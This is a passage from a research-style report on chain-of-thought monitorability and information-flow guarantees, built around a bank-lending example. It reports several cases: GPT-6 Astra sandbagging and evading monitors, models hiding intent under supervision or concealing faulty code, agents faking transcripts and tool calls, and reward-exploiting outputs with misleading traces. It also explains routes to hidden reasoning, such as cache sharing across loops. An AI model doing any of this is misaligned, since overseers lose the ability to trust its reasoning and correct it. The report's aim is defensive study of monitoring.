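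*Does DiffusionGemma do latent reasoning* reports that the model still performs well when it passes on only the most likely token, although it describes rare cases that complicate this finding. Redwood Research still rates DiffusionGemma as deep, because the numbers did not get their meaning from human material. It also doubts that tools for interpreting such numbers will keep up as models grow.

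The experiments are good evidence that DiffusionGemma seldom needs a long hidden chain. But a guarantee would require the developer to build the restriction into the released model, because the unrestricted model can still use the extra numbers. *How transparent is DiffusionGemma and why it matters* recommends that developers run similar audits on any new design that does more of its computation in hidden states.

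### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

On September 1, 2026, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, *The Information* reported that the model had a new architecture that could make its reasoning harder to monitor. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, the report described a looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times before it writes each token. Running 32 layers twice gives about the same depth as running 64 layers once. In *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (2026), Hashim quotes the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt as saying that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

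Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded that the depth of computation in the company's frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He called the reporting confused but neither confirmed nor denied that Astra loops its layers. Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki co-authored the paper by Korbak and colleagues, which urged developers to consider how their decisions affect monitoring.

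The looped design is so far known only from a press report, and OpenAI has not published the calculation behind its depth figure. OpenAI has confirmed that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's tests, Astra could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected when told to evade monitors, and it sometimes evaded them during sabotage tasks too.

The public evidence doesn't show that architecture caused this. Pachocki said monitoring was getting harder for reasons that don't depend on architectural changes. In November, OpenAI reported that some architectural changes improve reasoning without written steps, but that making a model better at predicting text does too. Reinforcement learning and training on other models' output can also give a model more control over what it writes.

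Pachocki's comparison with GPT-4, a model from 2023, is little help in judging how much Astra changed from its immediate predecessor. Redwood Research thinks that OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as they were. Greenblatt also raised the possibility that Astra's number of loops is adjustable, and that OpenAI has set it low for now and could easily increase it. In research on smaller looped models, a model trained with up to 32 loops could run with 64.

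A factor of two may also matter more than it seems. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes UK AI Security Institute tests in which models had to solve mathematics problems without writing any steps. Astra could solve problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with at most about 6 minutes for earlier models. Ward, Gould and colleagues, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, had projected 25 minutes by 2030, although the two estimates may not be directly comparable.

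*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* gives a rough rule, based on experiments on open models, that 1.3 times as many layers doubles the length of task a model can do without writing. By that rule, twice the depth would allow tasks about six times as long, which is close to the increase in the institute's tests. The match could easily be a coincidence, because the rule is uncertain, repeated layers probably help less than new ones, and the earlier models in those tests were not all as deep as GPT-4.

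Critics also argue that the depth of a looped model depends on how its cache works. If each loop has its own cache entries, the first loop can read only what it computed for earlier tokens, and the usual limit applies. But some designs share entries across loops to save memory.

Suppose a model runs up to 10 loops per token and has cache space for five. The sixth loop overwrites the first loop's entry, so the next token's first loop reads the sixth loop's result. The model can build on that result for five more loops and pass the new result on in the same way. After 1,000 tokens, all of which could be meaningless, the hidden chain could be about 5,000 loops long, although no token had more than 10.

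Pachocki didn't specify whether his figure covers one token or a whole response, or how Astra's cache works. Some who accept his reassurance reply that the reassurance would be close to a lie if Astra used this kind of sharing. No one has confirmed whether it does.

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) suggests a way to settle such disputes. Companies would report the depth of their most capable models, including internal prototypes, and outside evaluators would verify the figures. Evaluators wouldn't need to see the design if they could interview employees and the company gave staff a way to report false claims.

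### Short decisions and parallel work

Even a verified depth bound would give the bank little assurance that its model ignores where applicants live. A circuit can recognize the zip code 12345 in four steps, one to check all five digits at once and three to combine the results. The bound for Gemma 3 1B allows 4,490 steps, so a model could make the check and refuse the loan without writing anything about the applicant's address.

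The bound is more relevant to harm that takes long planning. An agent sabotaging a research project over several weeks would have to plan, observe the results and revise its plans, and a shallow model would have to put some of that work into text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models struggled to evade a monitor when the task required written reasoning. OpenAI found no steganographic reasoning in Astra and concluded that the risk of evasion may largely be limited to tasks that need less reasoning. In the UK institute's tests, recent models were better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, but they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words.

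But a model may not need to hide its whole plan. During an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, AI agents tampered with their own transcripts and faked some of their tool calls. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* argues that a model could use a trick like this to reason unmonitored, so it would need only enough hidden reasoning to set up the trick.

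It is also unclear how low the bound would have to be. Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, reported that the circuit complexity experts he consulted think a depth limit helps only if it is very low. He called a limit in the hundreds "a fake bound". Depth measures how long a computation takes when any number of operations can run at once, so even a shallow circuit can compare a great many possibilities in parallel.

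Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested whether filler tokens help models do hidden work. They gave 13 models arithmetic problems and told them to answer immediately. In one condition, the numbers from 1 to 100 appeared between the problem and the answer. This filler was the same every time, so it contained no information about the problem. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the models.

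| Model | Multi-step arithmetic, no filler | Multi-step arithmetic, filler | Four-digit multiplication, no filler | Four-digit multiplication, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 | 57.0 | 71.8 | 81.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 | 61.7 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5 | 40.2 | 61.0 | 65.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 | 32.7 | 70.6 | 77.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 | 9.7 | 69.6 | 69.2 |

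Claude Opus 4.6 improved even more on multi-step arithmetic, from 61.7% to 91.7%. However, the researchers could not insert the filler themselves for that model, and they warn that selection effects may have distorted the result.

Filler tokens don't let a transformer do a longer chain of calculations. The tokens never change, so they can't carry intermediate results, and the model still has the same number of layers. Filler does add positions where the model can work in parallel, but this probably explains only part of the improvement from filler. In one experiment with Qwen3-235B, some of the benefit remained when the filler positions couldn't attend to the problem, so the extra tokens may also have changed how the model directed its attention.

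Baherwani and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 4.5 a second goal. It had to multiply two numbers, but reply "N/A" whenever the product was odd. With filler, it followed this rule for 44.5% of the odd products, compared with 33.5% without, and its accuracy on the other problems did not fall. Filler gave no significant gain on two harder rules. The rule was in the instructions, so the model wasn't pursuing a secret aim of its own, but with filler it did more of the work for a second goal, and none of that work appeared in the text.

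The gains were small compared with those from written reasoning, and further training did not give Qwen3-235B a lasting benefit from filler. Still, the results show that a model's depth alone doesn't determine how much hidden computation it does.

Groups of agents can do far more hidden work than a single agent. If fifty agents could read one another's caches, they could exchange information and divide up a task without writing anything. Redwood Research warns that such sharing might add very little depth, so it also suggests tracking the total computation that agents can do together without writing text.

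### How the bound differs from the trace-only property

A depth bound limits how much a model can calculate between readable tokens, while the trace-only property limits what information the decision can depend on. A system can have either one without the other.

If the bank's deciding call receives only the trace, the trace-only property holds even if the call uses a latent-reasoning model that runs for a million hidden steps. An ordinary transformer that reads the whole application has much lower depth, but it can refuse the loan because of the zip code. Adding an attention mask wouldn't solve this, because the zip code can still influence the decision through the trace's hidden states, and a depth bound doesn't close that route either.

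If a task requires a longer chain of calculations than a model can complete between tokens, the model can't reliably get the right answer without writing something useful. But it is hard to show that a task needs such a chain. For example, a standard formula gives the balance of a loan after 360 monthly payments in a few steps, although working it out month by month takes 360 calculations, each based on the last. Complexity theorists have identified problems that probably have no such shortcut, including some kinds of planning, but their argument relies on widely believed conjectures and doesn't give an exact number of steps for an ordinary task.

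Even if a model has to write out a calculation in its trace, its decision doesn't have to follow from that calculation. The bank's model might need to write out a complicated forecast of an applicant's income and expenses, and the forecast might be correct and readable. But if the forecast showed that the applicant could barely afford the loan, the model could approve people with that forecast in one district and refuse them in another. The auditor would see the forecast but not the use of district, which would take only a few more steps that the model could do without writing them down.

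## Training, weights and shared hardware as further routes

A fresh context keeps the zip code out of the deciding call's input, but the deciding model may already know a good deal about zip codes. The proof for the two-call system held the weights fixed. With the weights included, the decision is

D = f(T, W, R),

where T is the trace, W the weights and R the random numbers. The proof works for any W, but it assumes that the hardware computes f in the same way for every applicant.

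### What the weights add to the trace

Suppose a trace contains the sentence "The applicant has rented the same apartment on Mill Lane for six years, so her housing costs are stable." The deciding model learned from public text that Mill Lane is in ZIP code 12345, and from the bank's old files that loan officers refused most people who lived there, so it refuses the loan. The trace-only property holds, but the auditor sees a sentence in the applicant's favor and nothing that links Mill Lane to the refusal.

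The weights are the same for every applicant, so they carry no information about this applicant in particular. They determine how the deciding model uses the information in the trace. Another bank's model, trained on different files, might approve the same applicant from the same trace, and neither the trace nor the decision would show why the two models differ.

Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, ran an experiment that separates the influence of the trace from that of the weights. They trained models on coding problems with a reward for solutions that passed some of the tests but not all of them. After training, gpt-oss-120b wrote such faulty solutions 61% of the time. When they gave its traces to the original model, without this training, the rate was 27%. Two other models showed similar drops, from 67% to 36% and from 59% to 26%.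 Both versions also received the problem, so this wasn't a trace-only system. But the problems and traces were the same for both, so most of the difference must come from the weights.

The difference was smaller on a task where the model scored two responses, because the traces often ended with the scores and the untrained model copied them.

The bank could run a similar test by giving its saved traces to several versions of the deciding model. If their decisions differed, that would show that training had put something into the weights that the traces leave out. The versions could still agree while relying on information missing from the traces, since all of them probably learned where Mill Lane is during training.

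### Separate experts for separate data

A more ambitious approach is to control which data can affect which weights. In *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture*, Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) define noninterference for training data. They divide the data into domains, such as one for each code repository, and give each user a list of permitted domains. If two training sets differ only in domains outside a user's list, the models trained on them must give the same distribution of outputs for any query from that user.

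An ordinary model can't meet this definition, because any training example may change any weight. Tiwari and colleagues start with a model trained on public text and add a small module, or expert, for each domain. Training on a domain changes only that domain's expert. For each query, the software selects the most relevant permitted experts, three by default, and combines their predictions. Ordinary mixture-of-experts models use a selector trained on all the data, but this software can't, because the selection must also meet the definition.

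They measured accuracy with perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The table shows how much each kind of training reduced perplexity compared with the public model alone.

| Data | Separate experts, all domains permitted | Ordinary training on all the data |
|---|---|---|
| 50 Reddit forums (GPT-2) | 38% | 48% |
| 79 code repositories (OPT) | 44–62% | about 75% |

With only one forum permitted, the reduction was 11.5%. The design added at most 1.9% to response time and 13% to the memory used on each processor, but it ran three processors in parallel. GPT-2 and OPT are old, small models, so these figures are a poor guide to the overhead for current models.

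One of the methods for selecting experts appears to break the definition. To speed up the search, it first groups similar domains using data from all of them, including those the user isn't allowed to access. A change in a forbidden domain could therefore regroup the permitted ones and lead the software to select different experts. Tiwari and colleagues recompute each group's center from permitted domains alone, but this doesn't undo the grouping. A slower method, which compares the query with each permitted domain, avoids the problem.

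The bank could train one expert on its old lending decisions and another on repayment records, then switch off the first. That would let it prove that the old refusals in 12345 didn't affect new decisions through that expert. But the underlying public model would still encode where Mill Lane is, and the other expert might learn from the repayment records to treat the street as a risk. The guarantee covers which data the model learned from, but the bank would also need to know what the model infers.

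### Training as an information flow

Information also enters the weights through rewards. In reinforcement learning, a reward r for a trace and decision changes the weights roughly in proportion to

r · ∇ log p(T, D | X).

The second factor is the direction of weight change that makes this trace and decision more likely for application X. If r depends on a monitor's verdict about the trace, the verdict influences the weights and, through them, every later trace. OpenAI found that under strong supervision of this kind, models can learn to hide their intent while continuing to misbehave. A monitor may then find nothing wrong with a misbehaving model's trace, even though a clean trace would once have been reliable evidence of good behavior.

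Rewarding only the final output doesn't fully solve this, because T is still in the formula. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) describes two kinds of "feedback spillover". Suppose the bank penalizes refusal letters that mention the applicant's district. Traces that mention the district tend to come before such letters, so training makes those traces rarer as well (conditional spillover). The same weights produce both letters and traces, so a habit learned for letters may carry over to traces (parametric spillover). The model could still refuse people because of where they live, while its traces mention the district less often.

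In 2025, Drori and colleagues showed that both effects can occur even when the trace is not an input to the reward. One of their remedies was to use separate models for reasoning and answering. Separate weights prevent parametric spillover, but conditional spillover remains if the reasoning model's reward depends on the answer. The bank could also remove conditional spillover by never training the writing model on the outcome of the deciding call, but the model's traces would then probably be less useful for the decision.

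*Monitorability Is Trainable* keeps one model but applies different training signals to different parts of its output. A signal that favors informative traces acts only on the trace's tokens. At the output's tokens, a penalty discourages changes in which outputs follow from a given trace, so it is costly for the model to give old words a new private meaning. The researchers tried this on a model that had learned to write code that failed hidden tests while concealing the failures from a monitor:

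| Training | Faulty solutions detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Informative traces, no penalty | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Informative traces, with penalty | 37.4% | 3.9% |

The penalty makes the monitor more usable, but the monitor still misses most faulty solutions. Both signals also change the same weights, so parametric spillover is still possible.

### When the reward contradicts the task

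Yan and Hewitt found that traces can become misleading even if nobody penalizes any content. They trained three models on three tasks, each with a reward that contradicted the instructions. In one task, the prompt set a word limit, but the reward favored exceeding it. Outputs could be three times as long as the limit, while the traces were mostly about how to stay within it. In another, the instructions were to compare two responses fairly, but the reward favored the one labeled as Gemini's over the one labeled as Claude's. Across all the tasks, a monitor flagged only 18% of the outputs that exploited the reward.

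A fresh context would help with only some of this. A model can exceed every word limit without using any information from the prompt, so the habit can be entirely in the weights. But to favor Gemini, it needs information about which response is Gemini's, and in a trace-only system that information would have to pass through the trace. Similarly, the bank's deciding model could become stricter with everyone without any sign in the text, but it could single out people from 12345 only if the traces helped to identify them.

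Yan and Hewitt's remedy is to have another model infer from the outputs and their rewards what the reward really favors, then train the original model again so that it writes this in its traces. The monitor's detection rate rose from 18% to 85%, but the monitor also flagged more of the models trained with the correct reward, especially on the comparison task.

### Rewards that saw the trace by accident

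Developers have sometimes accidentally exposed traces to the reward. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) discloses an error that let reward code see the traces in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's reinforcement-learning episodes. The affected episodes involved computer use, office work and some science tasks. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic doesn't know how much the error changed the models' reasoning, but thinks it plausible that it had some effect on their ability to keep secrets.

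Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists two earlier cases. A separate error exposed under 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6 to the reward, mostly near the end of training. Traces from Claude Opus 4 also reached the reward, apparently because Anthropic's priorities were unclear.

In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its graders (models that score outputs during training) had also received traces. It discovered this by scanning past training runs with an automatic detector it had built. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of episodes. OpenAI's measure of monitorability stayed fairly constant through the affected training, and the company concluded that substantial damage was unlikely.

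Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees, but explains what this evidence could miss. Suppose the model mentioned misaligned goals in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader marked down only those. About 15 episodes in a million would then have taught the model to stop mentioning such goals, without changing the general score. At the scale of a frontier training run, that might be enough to suppress these mentions. Redwood Research put the chance that the training had suppressed them at about 3%.

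The effects can also pass to later models. Anthropic began training Mythos Preview on transcripts from earlier models. Those models had learned from still earlier ones, going back to models with some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. In its work on serial depth, Redwood Research warns that a model with little hidden computation might even learn steganography from text written by a model with much more.

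### A flow policy for the training pipeline

Denning's labels are more useful in the training pipeline than inside a model, because ordinary software runs the pipeline. A developer could label reasoning traces and the monitor's verdicts as "held out" and forbid information from flowing from them to the reward or to the filters that choose training examples. If a grader receives a whole transcript, including the trace, its score inherits the label, and the software blocks training on that score.

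Redwood Research suggests a two-run test for the reward code, in which an engineer changes only the trace in a sample of episodes and checks whether the reward changes. If the grader is itself a language model, the engineer has to allow for random variation in its scores. A more basic check is to read what the grader receives. If 8% of episodes expose the trace to the grader, an audit of 100 randomly chosen episodes would miss the error only about once in 4,000 audits. For an error that affects 0.01% of episodes, the engineer would need to read about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of finding it. Running the reward code in a process that never receives the trace makes sampling unnecessary.

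Even perfect isolation of the trace leaves a gap, because a model can also reason in its output, which is meant to be graded. Redwood Research suspects that Anthropic's models sometimes do this and don't distinguish sharply between reasoning and output. The bank's software could keep the grader from seeing the trace, but if the refusal letter repeated the trace, the grader would still see the same text.

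People can carry information across the boundary too. Korbak and colleagues point out that developers who use a trace monitor to find and fix flaws in their training tasks may shape traces over successive training runs. Anthropic treats its main monitors somewhat like held-out test data and doesn't train against them. When one reveals a problem, engineers build a simple evaluation that reproduces it and develop the fix with a third set of data.

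This is a form of declassification, and small releases add up. Choosing one of eight trained models based on the monitor's results releases at most three bits, but a thousand such choices can release 3,000.

### Other requests in the same batch

After training, the deciding call still has to run on hardware, usually alongside other customers' requests. Servers process requests in batches to save time, and the other requests in a batch can slightly change the call's result through rounding differences.

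Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds them from left to right, each 4 is lost to rounding and the total is 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,010. Software for language models may split up its sums differently for different batch sizes, so the same trace can produce slightly different probabilities. The difference changes which token is chosen only when two tokens are nearly tied, but one changed token can change everything after it.

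Requests have affected each other more strongly in some mixture-of-experts models. These models send each token to a few of many modules, and in some designs a module accepts only a fixed number of tokens per batch. If one customer's tokens fill a module, the model handles another customer's tokens differently. In 2024, Hayes and colleagues showed in a small experiment that an attacker could use this to change the output of someone else's request. Many newer models drop no tokens, which closes that route, but rounding effects remain.

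If the rest of the batch is unrelated to the applicant, these effects are additional noise. But suppose the bank processes applications one district at a time, with writing and deciding calls in the same batches. The deciding call for an applicant from 12345 then shares the machine with other applications from 12345, and their text can affect the call's result. The influence would probably be tiny and erratic, but it would still violate the trace-only property, and an engineer who checked only the deciding call's input would miss it.

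Batch-invariant computation fixes the order of the additions for each request, whatever else is in the batch. In 2025, researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, sent the same prompt to a Qwen3 model 1,000 times with random sampling switched off and got 80 different answers. With batch-invariant software, all 1,000 were identical. In a speed test, an improved version of the software took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. The bank's deciding call is short, so the delay would probably be acceptable.

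### Seeds and replay

A language model's "random" choices usually come from a formula that turns a starting number, the seed, into a sequence of numbers. A batch-invariant system should make the same decision every time it runs with the same weights, software, trace and seed. The bank can therefore record these items and let an auditor replay any decision on a separate machine that has never received the application.

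A successful replay is stronger evidence than an ordinary test. It shows that the trace, weights and seed were enough to produce this decision, even if the auditor doesn't trust the bank's server. If the bank replays every decision and all of them match, any information about the application that reached the original server by another route made no difference to the results.

Without exact arithmetic, the argument is much weaker. If rounding makes 0.5% of decisions fail to replay, a program could secretly overrule the model for 0.4% of applicants, and those cases could be mistaken for rounding failures.

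Whoever chooses the seed can also influence the decision. If a trace gives a 30% chance of refusal, someone who wanted to refuse the applicant could try seeds until one produced a refusal, which would take just over three attempts on average. A replay with that seed would match perfectly. The bank could prevent this by committing to a list of seeds before any applications arrive and using them in order, with no repeated calls.

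It could also avoid seeds by always taking the most probable token. But then a trace with a 51% chance of refusal would always lead to refusal, and when two tokens were nearly tied, a small rounding error could decide the outcome.

### Response time

Murray and colleagues left timing channels out of the seL4 proof, and language models introduce more of them. A model takes longer to process a long application and to generate a long trace. If the bank allows 30 seconds for both calls together and sends anything slower to a manager, the length of the application can affect the outcome even when the trace is the same. Similarly, if a busy server switches to a smaller model and applications from one district tend to arrive together, the district can affect the outcome.

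The bank can close these routes by setting the deciding call's limit in tokens instead of seconds, giving the call no access to a clock, and always using the same model. If the behavior of other programs depends on when a decision arrives, the bank can also hold all decisions and release them at a fixed time.

### The assumptions side by side

| Assumption | How ordinary software meets it | What a learned system would need |
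|---|---|---|
| The program is the same for everyone | A fixed, signed version of the code | Fixed, signed weights and a log of every update |
| Reviewers know what intermediate values mean | Named variables and documented formats | Tests with independent readers and other weights; no proof exists for free text |
| Reviewers know what shaped the program | People wrote the code, and others can read it | Separate experts for each data source, selected using permitted data only |
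| Feedback doesn't corrupt the evidence | Reviewers can see how each fix changed the code | Reward code that never receives traces or monitor verdicts, and limits on what people pass on |
| The list of channels is complete | Isolated processes and a model of the machine | The same, plus controls on caches, batches, expert capacity and repeated calls |
| Identical inputs give identical results | Deterministic code, often with whole-number arithmetic | Batch-invariant computation and replay |
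| Random numbers are independent of the input | A separate random number generator | Seeds fixed before the application arrives |
| Timing doesn't affect the result | Fixed time slots, or an explicit exclusion from the proof | Token limits, no clock and no switching between models |
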